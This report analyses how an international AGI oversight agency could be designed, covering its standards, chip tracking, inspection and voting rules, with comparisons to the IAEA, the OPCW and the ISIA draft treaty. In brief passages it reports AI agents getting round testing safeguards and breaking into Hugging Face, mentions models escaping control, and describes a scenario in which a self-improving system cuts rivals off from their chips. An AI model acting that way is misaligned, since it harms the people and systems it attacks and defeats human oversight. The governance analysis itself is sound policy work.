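# Designing an International AGI Oversight Agency: Standards, Compute Tracking, Inspection and Public Accountability

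## What the agency would be, and how it differs from a diplomatic forum

An international AGI oversight agency is a proposed permanent body through which states would jointly supervise the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Its staff would write safety tests, track the chips companies use to train large models, visit data centres and laboratories, and publish what they found. No such agency exists. Its advocates usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, as a model. The other obvious model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is a closer model in one respect, because much of what it inspects is ordinary commercial industry.

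Governments already discuss AI at the UN, at a series of summits held in different countries, and through a network of national testing institutes. An agency would cost far more than any of these and would probably take years to negotiate, so it has to offer something that these forums can't. Mainly, it could check whether what governments tell one another about their own and their companies' AI work is true.

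### Terms and working parts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change every few months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so an agency whose powers began when AGI arrived would spend its early years arguing about whether it had arrived. The agency can avoid this by tying duties to things its staff can measure, and the two main candidates are compute and capability.

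Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. For large models, it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand of these chips would need about 116 days at full efficiency, and longer in practice because real chips run well below that. A run of this size needs a large building and a lot of power, so compute appeals to anyone who wants something an inspector can count.

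Testers measure a model's capability by running an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. The result depends partly on the harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions that the testers wrap around the model. A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which extra duties begin. For example, a threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. An agency would need both evaluations and chip counts. Inspectors can count chips before a model exists, but the count is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. An evaluation measures the danger more directly, but it requires a model to test, and the harness limits its accuracy.

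The agency in this design has four parts. The standards division writes the tests and sets the capability thresholds. The compute office keeps a register of chips and data centres and looks for large unreported training runs. The technical inspectorate visits sites to check that members' reports are accurate. The public accountability arm publishes findings, takes complaints and opens the agency's own work to outside reviewers. A secretariat of permanent staff under a Director-General runs all four. A governing council, made up of a small group of member states, supervises the secretariat between full conferences. The pieces come from draft treaties, academic proposals and the practice of existing agencies, but the split into four is an illustrative assumption, and no published blueprint seems to divide the work in quite this way.

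Most of the remaining terms come from the IAEA and the OPCW. A declaration is a member's formal statement of its chips, data centres, training runs or models. Safeguards are the measures an agency uses to check that declarations are correct and complete. A declaration can be accurate about every site it covers and still omit another. A routine inspection, a scheduled or short-notice visit to a declared site, will catch a false entry. To find an omitted site, inspectors may need a challenge inspection. This is a visit requested on suspicion of a violation, possibly to an undeclared site. Both kinds of visit put trade secrets at risk, so inspection agencies work out rules of managed access, under which inspectors check a particular fact while the host shields unrelated secrets.

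### Five tests

This report uses five tests to distinguish an agency from a diplomatic forum. They are a working definition with no legal standing, and a body can pass only some of them.

- The body employs its own engineers, evaluators and inspectors, who stay in post between meetings.
- Those staff have a legal right of access to sites, records or models, and a host cannot lawfully turn them away just because the visit is unwelcome.
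- Members have a duty to declare, on a schedule and in a set format.
- Members have delegated to the body the power to update technical rules without a new treaty.
- Its budget comes from contributions that members owe by formula, so the work doesn't hang on the next gift.

| Body | Permanent technical staff | Legal right of access | Duty to declare | Power to update technical rules | Assured budget |
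|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No; UN officials support the meetings | No | No | No | No dues of its own |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No; 40 experts in a personal capacity, with UN support | No | No | No | No dues of its own |
| AI summits | No; each host organises its own | No | No | No | No |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | In the national institutes, not in the network | Only what national law or a developer's consent gives | No | Members share methods; nobody has to adopt them | National budgets |
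| IAEA | Yes | Yes, under safeguards agreements | Yes, for nuclear material and facilities | In part | Yes, plus voluntary funds |
| OPCW | Yes | Yes, under the Convention | Yes, for listed chemicals and plants | Yes, for technical annexes | Yes, plus voluntary funds |

The UN General Assembly created both the Dialogue and the Panel in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Panel is a scientific body whose 40 members summarise the evidence for policymakers without prescribing policy. One of its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the dangers were real and imminent, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*. The Panel could provide much of the science for an agency's standards division, but its members have no right to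 inspect laboratories and depend on what developers and national institutes publish or choose to share.

The AI summits show how a forum without a permanent staff can drift from its original purpose. Britain held the first in November 2023 and called it a safety summit. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, describes a marked shift in Paris from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", by which the hosts meant adoption of the technology. Participants from over 100 countries came, and the closing text, the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. These may all be worthwhile, but none continues the previous year's safety work, and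 the summits had no permanent staff responsible for objecting to the change.

The network of national institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is harder to classify as an agency or a forum because its members do test models and have run joint testing exercises. But the network has no powers of its own, only those that governments give their institutes. If a government gives its institute a legal right to test models, that right applies only in that country.

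Even the two real agencies, the IAEA and the OPCW, differ in their delegated power to update the rules. When the IAEA's board asked in 1992 for earlier notice of new nuclear facilities, each state had to accept the change in its own arrangement with the agency. Iran did so in 2003, then announced in 2007 that it would return to the old rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW administers, has a simplified procedure for changing its technical annexes. Member states used it in November 2019 to add the Novichok family of nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020 without a round of ratifications. Because an AI threshold can become outdated within a year, the OPCW's arrangement looks like a much better starting point for AI. Neither agency's record shows that passing all five tests is enough for a body to work well. IAEA inspectors,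 for example, have no rights in a state that has no safeguards agreement.

### Who has asked for an agency

In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and the General Assembly went on to create both. The experts also wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement.

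In 2025 a smaller panel went a step further. Nine experts wrote a report on the transition to AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, chaired the panel, whose members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. According to Glenn, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, they want the General Assembly to agree on four things:

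1. a global observatory that would track AGI research and give member states early warning;
2. an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI;
3. a UN framework convention with flexible protocols;
4. a feasibility study on a UN AGI agency.

The panel asked for a study, cautioning that managing AGI is far more complex than the IAEA's task of managing nuclear systems. The certification system would be most of a standards division's work. The panel wants certifiers to verify that an AGI is aligned with human values and non-deceptive, which is the hard part and has no agreed solution. Glenn wants to move faster than the wording of the fourth item suggests. He urges people to write to their presidents and foreign ministers for a General Assembly session leading to an International AGI Agency, and he wants the whole programme finished in three years.

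Governments joined in on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories write that capable systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They make three demands:

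1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

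The institution in the third demand would have a use for a standards division, and its verification role would require something like a compute office and an inspectorate. Nothing in the demand corresponds to a public accountability arm. The demand is also only to "explore" such an institution, which falls well short of creating one. As the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes, the Call sets up no agency, fixes no thresholds and starts no testing regime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still welcomed it.

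Reports differ on how many countries signed the Call. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives 20, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 plus the European Commission, and *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (InfoCom, 2026) gives 22. The Finnish list of 21 September resolves most of the discrepancy. It has 22 names, but Finland's president and prime minister both appear, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, which leaves 20 states. They include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remains open to other leaders, so 20 is the minimum for any later count.

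Stanciuc names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as not having signed, and their absence matters more than the total. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that week that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reported. The two organisers had tried to make it easier for governments to join. According to InfoCom, Stubb personally preferred a new UN body like the IAEA but left the legal form undecided because some governments had reservations about the UN, and he and Støre chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Støre also compared the proposed body to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

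From industry, the best-known voice for an agency is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Some of the evidence for his view is on the record. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he said that the world "may need something like an IAEA", and in particular one able to respond rapidly to change, in the account of Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. The rest is second-hand. On 19 October 2026 the technology news site The Information, relying on people familiar with an internal conversation, reported that Altman had described to his staff three ways in which the AI race might end. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) gives the three as follows:

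- An international body on the pattern of the IAEA would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the worldwide use of compute.
- Under the "Demis plan", a reference to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge into one organisation, much as European states pool their particle physics at CERN.
- Under the "Eliezer plan", a reference to the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single developer would be first to build a system that improves itself, and could then "melt" everyone else's chips, meaning cut its rivals off from them.

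Altman called the single-developer ending terrible and reportedly favoured the IAEA-style body, though how firmly is unclear. *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (Correio do Estado) says only that he seemed to support it. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International) reports that he also told staff OpenAI could not afford to lose ground to competitors. The company has given itself a year to decide which path to back. This is thin evidence of what inspections OpenAI would accept. Still, the body he reportedly described would be stronger than anything in the Call, which never mentions compute.

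### What governments and companies signed in Paris

Seven weeks after the Call, governments and companies agreed on a text that shows how much a diplomatic forum can achieve. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron gathered around fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a voluntary declaration, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

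Some of the commitments are quite specific. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

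The declaration, however, fails all five tests. It provides for no staff and no budget. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which gives evaluators no rights. The promise to disclose comes close to a duty to declare, but it has no schedule or set format, and nobody is assigned to check what is disclosed. Signatories undertake to respect safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so supervision remains national. They see value in exploring whether a shared institution for cooperation would help, and what its scope could be.

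The published copies of the declaration differ in one small way that bears on the prospects for an agency. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification" from that sentence, most likely because Ottawa posted an earlier draft. Even in the French and Dutch versions, none of the commitments follow up on verification.

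The lists of signatories also differ. The Canadian copy, which notes that its list was still being updated, has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Nine is probably the better figure for states, because all three added governments took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), and could plausibly have signed late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, although the US Treasury Secretary,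 Scott Bessent, took part.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". That claim is too broad, because a common format for evaluation results could help outsiders compare different companies' tests even if nobody enforces it. But his point holds for the parts that burden companies, such as the shutdown mechanisms, where a signatory that did nothing would be very hard to catch.

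### The case for keeping to forums and networks

Many people who worry about frontier AI think building an agency would be a mistake. The alternative is a distributed network in which national institutes test models under their own laws, share methods and warn one another, while governments keep negotiating at summits and UN meetings.

A forum's most obvious advantage is speed. The Paris text appeared within two months of the Call, and no parliament had to ratify it. When the Call came out, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, and that the companies can carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He said the European Union and the United States could already hold them to account under existing European legislation and laws against computer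 intrusion. His argument supports domestic enforcement more than it supports forums, but it counts against an agency if governments use the negotiations as an excuse to wait.

Forums are also easier to join. Companies can sign a declaration alongside governments, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris, whereas a treaty binds states. A government that would never accept foreign inspectors may still send a minister to a meeting, as Bessent's presence shows. In a network, several institutes can also test the same model independently and catch each other's mistakes. If a single agency used a bad test, or a powerful member pressured its staff, every country would get the same wrong answer.

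Infobae reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing an industry version, a self-regulatory Standards Authority for Frontier AI modeled on the private body that oversees stockbrokers in the United States, and plan to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would shelter the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Such a body might well have permanent staff and a steady income, but its right of access would presumably depend on its members' agreement and so would not extend to companies or countries that stayed out.

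This argument is partly right. A network is probably enough for common test methods, shared incident reports and general scientific understanding, and it is available now. But there is no need to choose between a network and an agency. The Call's signatories want to build on existing mechanisms, and an agency's standards division could start from whatever the institutes have worked out.

A network of national institutes can share methods, but that isn't enough when one government has to rely on a claim about another country's models. Suppose two rival states each agree not to conduct training runs above a certain size. Each will want to know that the other is complying, and a report from the rival's own institute won't settle the question, because the institute answers to the government under suspicion. Inspectors from third countries might settle it if the host has accepted their right of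 entry in advance.

Diplomatic forums produce texts quickly but can be slow to act. In November 2026, three years after the first summit, the signatories in Paris were still pledging to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. An agency would be slow to set up, but with delegated power over its technical rules it could change a threshold in months, much as the OPCW's members did when they added the Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals.

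The case for an agency depends on whether governments will ever want to make their own restraint conditional on other governments' restraint. If they won't, a network can do nearly everything worth doing, and the money for an inspectorate would be better spent on the national institutes. If they will, someone has to check compliance, and only the IAEA and the OPCW, of the bodies in the table, have the powers to do that. The weak point of the argument for an agency is membership. The 20 states on the Call's September list could found one now, but its inspectors would have no right to visit a data centre in the United States or China.

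## Setting the mandate, the membership and the governing bodies

Support for the Call has grown since September, and by November more than 30 countries backed it, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Governments still disagree about what to build. At the General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, while Germany wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting and Britain a set of global principles. Before the agency can hire inspectors, its founders have to decide what it is for, whom it oversees, what status it has in international law and who votes on what.

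They would have plenty of designs to borrow from. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Four designs are particularly useful here:

- Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states.
- Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketched an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and might also check compliance.
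- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of national testing institutes.
- *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Its purpose would be to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity.

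The ISIA draft is the only one of the four written as a treaty, so it is the easiest to test line by line. Its drafters caution that they are not policymakers or experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

### What the agency is for

A narrow mandate would cover only the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. A broad mandate would add everyday harms like fraud, disinformation and job losses.

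The case for a broad mandate comes largely from countries that don't build frontier models. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African and other Global South countries may bear a disproportionate share of these everyday harms, including automated decisions based on foreign data and assumptions. A government in that position would benefit little from an agency that monitors only a few dozen data centres in America and China.

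Even so, a narrow mandate seems better for the agency's binding duties. An inspector can check whether a training run took place, and a tester can check whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Nobody can inspect a country for compliance with a duty to avoid labour disruption, and governments don't agree on what counts as disinformation. A narrow mandate also involves fewer companies. Belfield thought governance of frontier AI could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world, whereas the everyday harms involve nearly every business that uses AI. National regulators and the UN Dialogue can work on those harms without inspectors.

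The founders must also decide whether the agency will cover military AI. Trager and colleagues excluded systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They expected military arms control to move slowly and the serious risks to appear first in the private sector. Excluding military AI would make the agency much easier to join, but a government could then remove its best laboratory from the agency's oversight by putting it under the defence ministry. Rivals hoping to rely on each other's restraint would notice this gap at once. Under the ISIA draft, each member promises to follow the training limits itself and to hold its companies to them.

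How much monitoring the agency needs also depends on its mandate. In a table of what different goals require, Ho and colleagues marked compliance monitoring as a "maybe" for safe development and use, and as a "yes" only for managing geopolitical risks. If the founders mainly want better safety practice, they could start with standards and technical help, and add an inspectorate when rival governments are ready to limit themselves.

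### Whether it should share benefits

Besides carrying out inspections, the IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and power. Belfield would give his agency the same dual mandate. "Chips for Peace", published in Lawfare, proposes a similar bargain in which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. Such an offer might well attract members. According to Chatham House, anxiety about access to frontier technology has made middle powers less keen on strict governance.

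The difficulty is that the agency would be handing out technology that could be misused. A general-purpose model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons, whereas a radiotherapy machine won't help anyone build a nuclear bomb. Ho and colleagues assigned access to AI to a separate body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, and warned that even this body might struggle to distribute systems widely because they could be misused. In the ISIA draft, voluntary contributions fund help for members, while compulsory dues fund the regular budget.

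As a reasonable compromise, the agency could share what its staff need to produce anyway, such as test suites and training for national regulators. Trager and colleagues suggest it could also monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do it. A separate body could then handle access to models and chips, so that the officials who judge a country's compliance aren't also responsible for keeping it happy as a customer.

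### Overseeing states or overseeing companies

Trager and colleagues took their main idea from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the national authorities that supervise airlines and publishes how well each country complies with its standards. It leaves enforcement to other countries. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. An AI version would work in four steps:

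1. Members agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
3. The agency audits the state's system of regulation and certifies the state if it passes.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

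After a grace period, a state would have to put the trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. No member could then leave the unpleasant work of enforcement to the others. The design also keeps foreign inspectors out of the laboratories in most cases, which reduces the risk that a state will use a monitoring body to gain access to another country's technology.

This would suit a country with a few AI companies and a government that nobody suspects of cheating. It's much weaker for the United States and China, because a regulator answers to the government under suspicion, just as a national testing institute does. The trade penalty also mainly threatens smaller economies. It's hard to imagine many countries giving up American AI products because an agency had withdrawn a certificate.

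At present there isn't much to certify either. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more rules, but it splits supervision among several ministries and agencies. Many of its best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

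The ISIA would oversee hardware and training runs directly. Members would register their large clusters of AI chips and keep them in declared facilities, where the agency's staff could monitor and inspect them. They would also report training runs of intermediate size in advance, and the agency could order a pause if it saw something worrying. This direct oversight is far more intrusive, but it doesn't rely on the national regulator's honesty.

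Belfield's agency would begin near the ICAO model and move towards inspection. In his five phases, national institutes run the first evaluations, their network develops, AI summits work out the safeguards, the agency starts to monitor compliance, and finally it tries out data centre audits. States without a certified regulatory system couldn't import advanced chips. The sequence is sensible, but it relies on the summits, whose focus shifted away from safety in Paris five months after Belfield wrote. He also assumed that progress would continue to depend heavily on compute, and conceded that his case for the scheme would be much less persuasive if it didn't.

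| Design | Main purpose | What it checks | Benefit-sharing | What induces states to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards for civilian AI | National regulation; companies if a state wants the service | In the agency or a separate body | Trade in AI products and chips |
| Ho and colleagues | Safety standards and help with applying them | Possibly compliance | In a separate body | Left as an open problem |
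| Belfield | Safeguards for frontier AI, and wider access to it | National regulation, then data centres | Yes | Access to advanced chips |
| ISIA draft | Preventing superintelligence | Chips, training runs and research | Through voluntary funds | Only members may own or run the relevant chips |

The agency would probably need both methods. As an illustrative assumption, it would certify every member's regulation and directly inspect the few members that host frontier data centres. Diplomats will be reminded of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which also has two classes of membership: five nuclear powers keep their weapons and everyone else accepts inspection. In this agency, however, the strongest states would have the heavier duties. Smaller members would find that fairer, but it would give the United States and China another reason not to join.

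### How a treaty reaches a company

Even with direct inspection, the agency would have no authority of its own over OpenAI or DeepSeek. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if a company locks out the inspectors, its government is in breach. Each government therefore has to pass a law that places the treaty's duties on companies and penalizes those that refuse. The ISIA draft relies on this approach throughout. For example, each member promises not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the training limits.

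The United States has passed laws to implement treaties before, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives two examples. After the country ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act in 1998 to make American companies comply with it. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol.

National law can weaken a treaty duty. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention has no such exception. If Congress copied that clause into a law implementing an AI treaty, the president could use it to refuse inspections that the treaty requires.

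Constitutions also limit what an agency can do. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech likely covers model algorithms, but not weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They also think that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. A treaty can't override the US Constitution, so if an agency had powers over published research, the United States, its most important member, might be unable to put them into effect. Duties concerning chips are less open to constitutional challenge. The ISIA's drafters suggest that the US government could even take chips from their owners for a public purpose if it paid compensation.

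A government that already has the legal power can act against a company overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) criticises the process as opaque and unpredictable. Anthropic says the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A national law that implements an AI treaty should let the government act as quickly, but it should also require the government to state its evidence and let the company appeal.

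The treaty also has to deal with companies that operate in several countries. When an American company trains a model in the Gulf, the host country controls access to the data center, while the United States has more power over the company's managers and records. The treaty must require both governments to declare the training run, or each can leave it to the other.

### Inside the UN or outside it, and who joins first

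The General Assembly could create an agency by resolution, as it created the Scientific Panel. No state would have to ratify the resolution, and none could veto it. But an Assembly resolution can't oblige a state to admit inspectors, so the agency would be another forum for discussion.

At the other extreme, a group of governments could set up a body outside the UN without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, was set up this way. The founders of such a body could start quickly and choose their partners, but outsiders would have less reason to accept rules they had no part in writing. Trager and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between the speed of private bodies and the greater legitimacy of broad intergovernmental ones.

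The IAEA and the OPCW each have their own treaty, members and budget, and a formal agreement to cooperate with the UN. This seems the best form for an AI agency. A separate treaty can create a right of access, and the UN link gives the agency a route to the Security Council when a member breaks the rules. This form also makes it easier to include Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips and is not a UN member. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and the ISIA proposal includes a similar arrangement for AI.

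Governments may not decide soon. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

Membership is harder to settle than legal form. The ISIA draft opens membership to all states but considers starting with only the United States and China. A two-country arrangement could meet each side's needs while requiring them to give up the least autonomy and secrecy, and other states could join later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise propose a coalition led by those two countries that would restrict the scale of AI training.

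In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification and independent audits.

Whether inspection would be enough to sustain an agreement between the US and China depends on what each country prefers. If each likes mutual restraint best, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back, the main obstacle is uncertainty about what the other is doing, which inspectors can reduce. If each would rather race even when it knows the other is holding back, inspection alone won't help, and the agreement also needs penalties. Some officials in both capitals probably hold each view. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026),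 in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draw on past cooperation between the two countries to explore what they could verify, and don't assume that verification would solve everything.

The founders should at least make sure no single power can block the agency by staying out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but still isn't in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any states, and it took effect in 1997. An AI treaty could follow the Convention's approach, with one added condition. For example, the agency could start work once a modest number of states had ratified, but limits on training would apply only after both the United States and China had joined. Early members could then hire staff and develop tests before having to restrain their own companies.

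### The conference, the council and the Director-General

Article III of the ISIA draft sets up three organs, whose names come from the OPCW. The Conference of the Parties includes every member, with one vote each, and meets at least once a year. It decides overall policy, adopts the budget and elects members of the Executive Council. It can also revise the treaty's annexes, but only on the council's recommendation. The Technical Secretariat does the daily work under a Director-General.

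The Executive Council has most of the power. It has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). The conference elects the other ten for two-year terms, with fair geographic representation. Each council member has one vote, so none of the five can veto decisions as it can in the Security Council.

The drafters chose the five because they were also the NPT's original nuclear powers, and the NPT would likely have failed without them. The list fits AI less well. Russia would get a permanent seat although it has no leading frontier developer. The Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory used with those chips, would both have to win election. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the OPCW's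 council reserves some for those with the largest chemical industries. If a similar rule for AI reserved seats based on compute and chip production, the countries holding them could change as the industry moved, though the United States and China would qualify under any version of the rule.

Board seats need not be limited to states. Trager and colleagues want technical experts and civil society to sit alongside frontier and non-frontier states. Governments are unlikely to let an outside researcher vote on whether to inspect a military data centre, but they might accept non-voting seats, which would make it harder for them to misrepresent the technical advice.

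The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. Under Article III, the council appoints and can recall the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes if all 15 members vote. Six members could therefore block an appointment or a recall. The five permanent members would need one ally to do either.

The OPCW's history is a reason to keep that threshold high. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the organisation's first Director-General, José Bustani. The conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A voting rule won't stop a powerful member from threatening to withhold its dues. But Article III doesn't require any grounds for recall, and the treaty could at least limit it to stated ones, such as serious misconduct.

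The Director-General also has an emergency power. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change three things:

- the limits on the size of training runs;
- the size at which a chip cluster comes under monitoring;
- the boundaries of restricted research.

The change lapses after thirty days unless a majority of the council approves it. This is much faster than the OPCW's procedure for its chemical lists. The agency in this design would need to add capability thresholds to the list.

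The drafters acknowledge that leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, and they suggest different procedures for different rules as an alternative. One sensible split would be to let the Director-General tighten a rule for thirty days but not loosen one. The treaty should also forbid reissuing the same change when the thirty days end, which Article III doesn't rule out.

### Counting the votes on an inspection

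The ISIA's council must approve each challenge inspection by a majority. Article III does not specify whether this means a majority of all 15 seats or of the members who vote. If all 15 members vote, approval requires eight votes under either reading, so eight members can block an inspection by voting no.

Members can block an inspection more easily by staying away from the vote. The council needs a quorum of two thirds, or ten of its 15 members, so it can't vote if six are absent. If the United States asked for an inspection of a site in China, China and Russia could stop it by staying away and persuading four of the ten elected members to do the same. The United States, Britain and France would need only three elected members to block an inspection of a site in Texas. Article III also doesn't bar the accused state from voting.

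Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The council may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, three quarters of all 41 members, so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote to let it proceed. Neither the state that made the request nor the state under suspicion may take part in the decision.

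| | ISIA draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the council | 15 | 41 |
| What the council decides | Whether to approve the inspection | Whether to stop it |
| Votes needed for that decision | 8, if everyone votes | 31 |
| If the council cannot decide | No inspection | The inspection goes ahead |
| Fewest states that can block an inspection | 6 by staying away, or 8 by voting no | 31 |
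| Fewest states that can make sure it happens | 8, if everyone votes | 11, or 9 if both states in the dispute have seats |

The Convention's rule would also work in a smaller council. With 15 seats, a three-quarters majority to stop an inspection would take 12 votes, so any four members could ensure that it went ahead. If the accused and the accuser both had seats and couldn't vote, any two of the remaining 13 members could do so.

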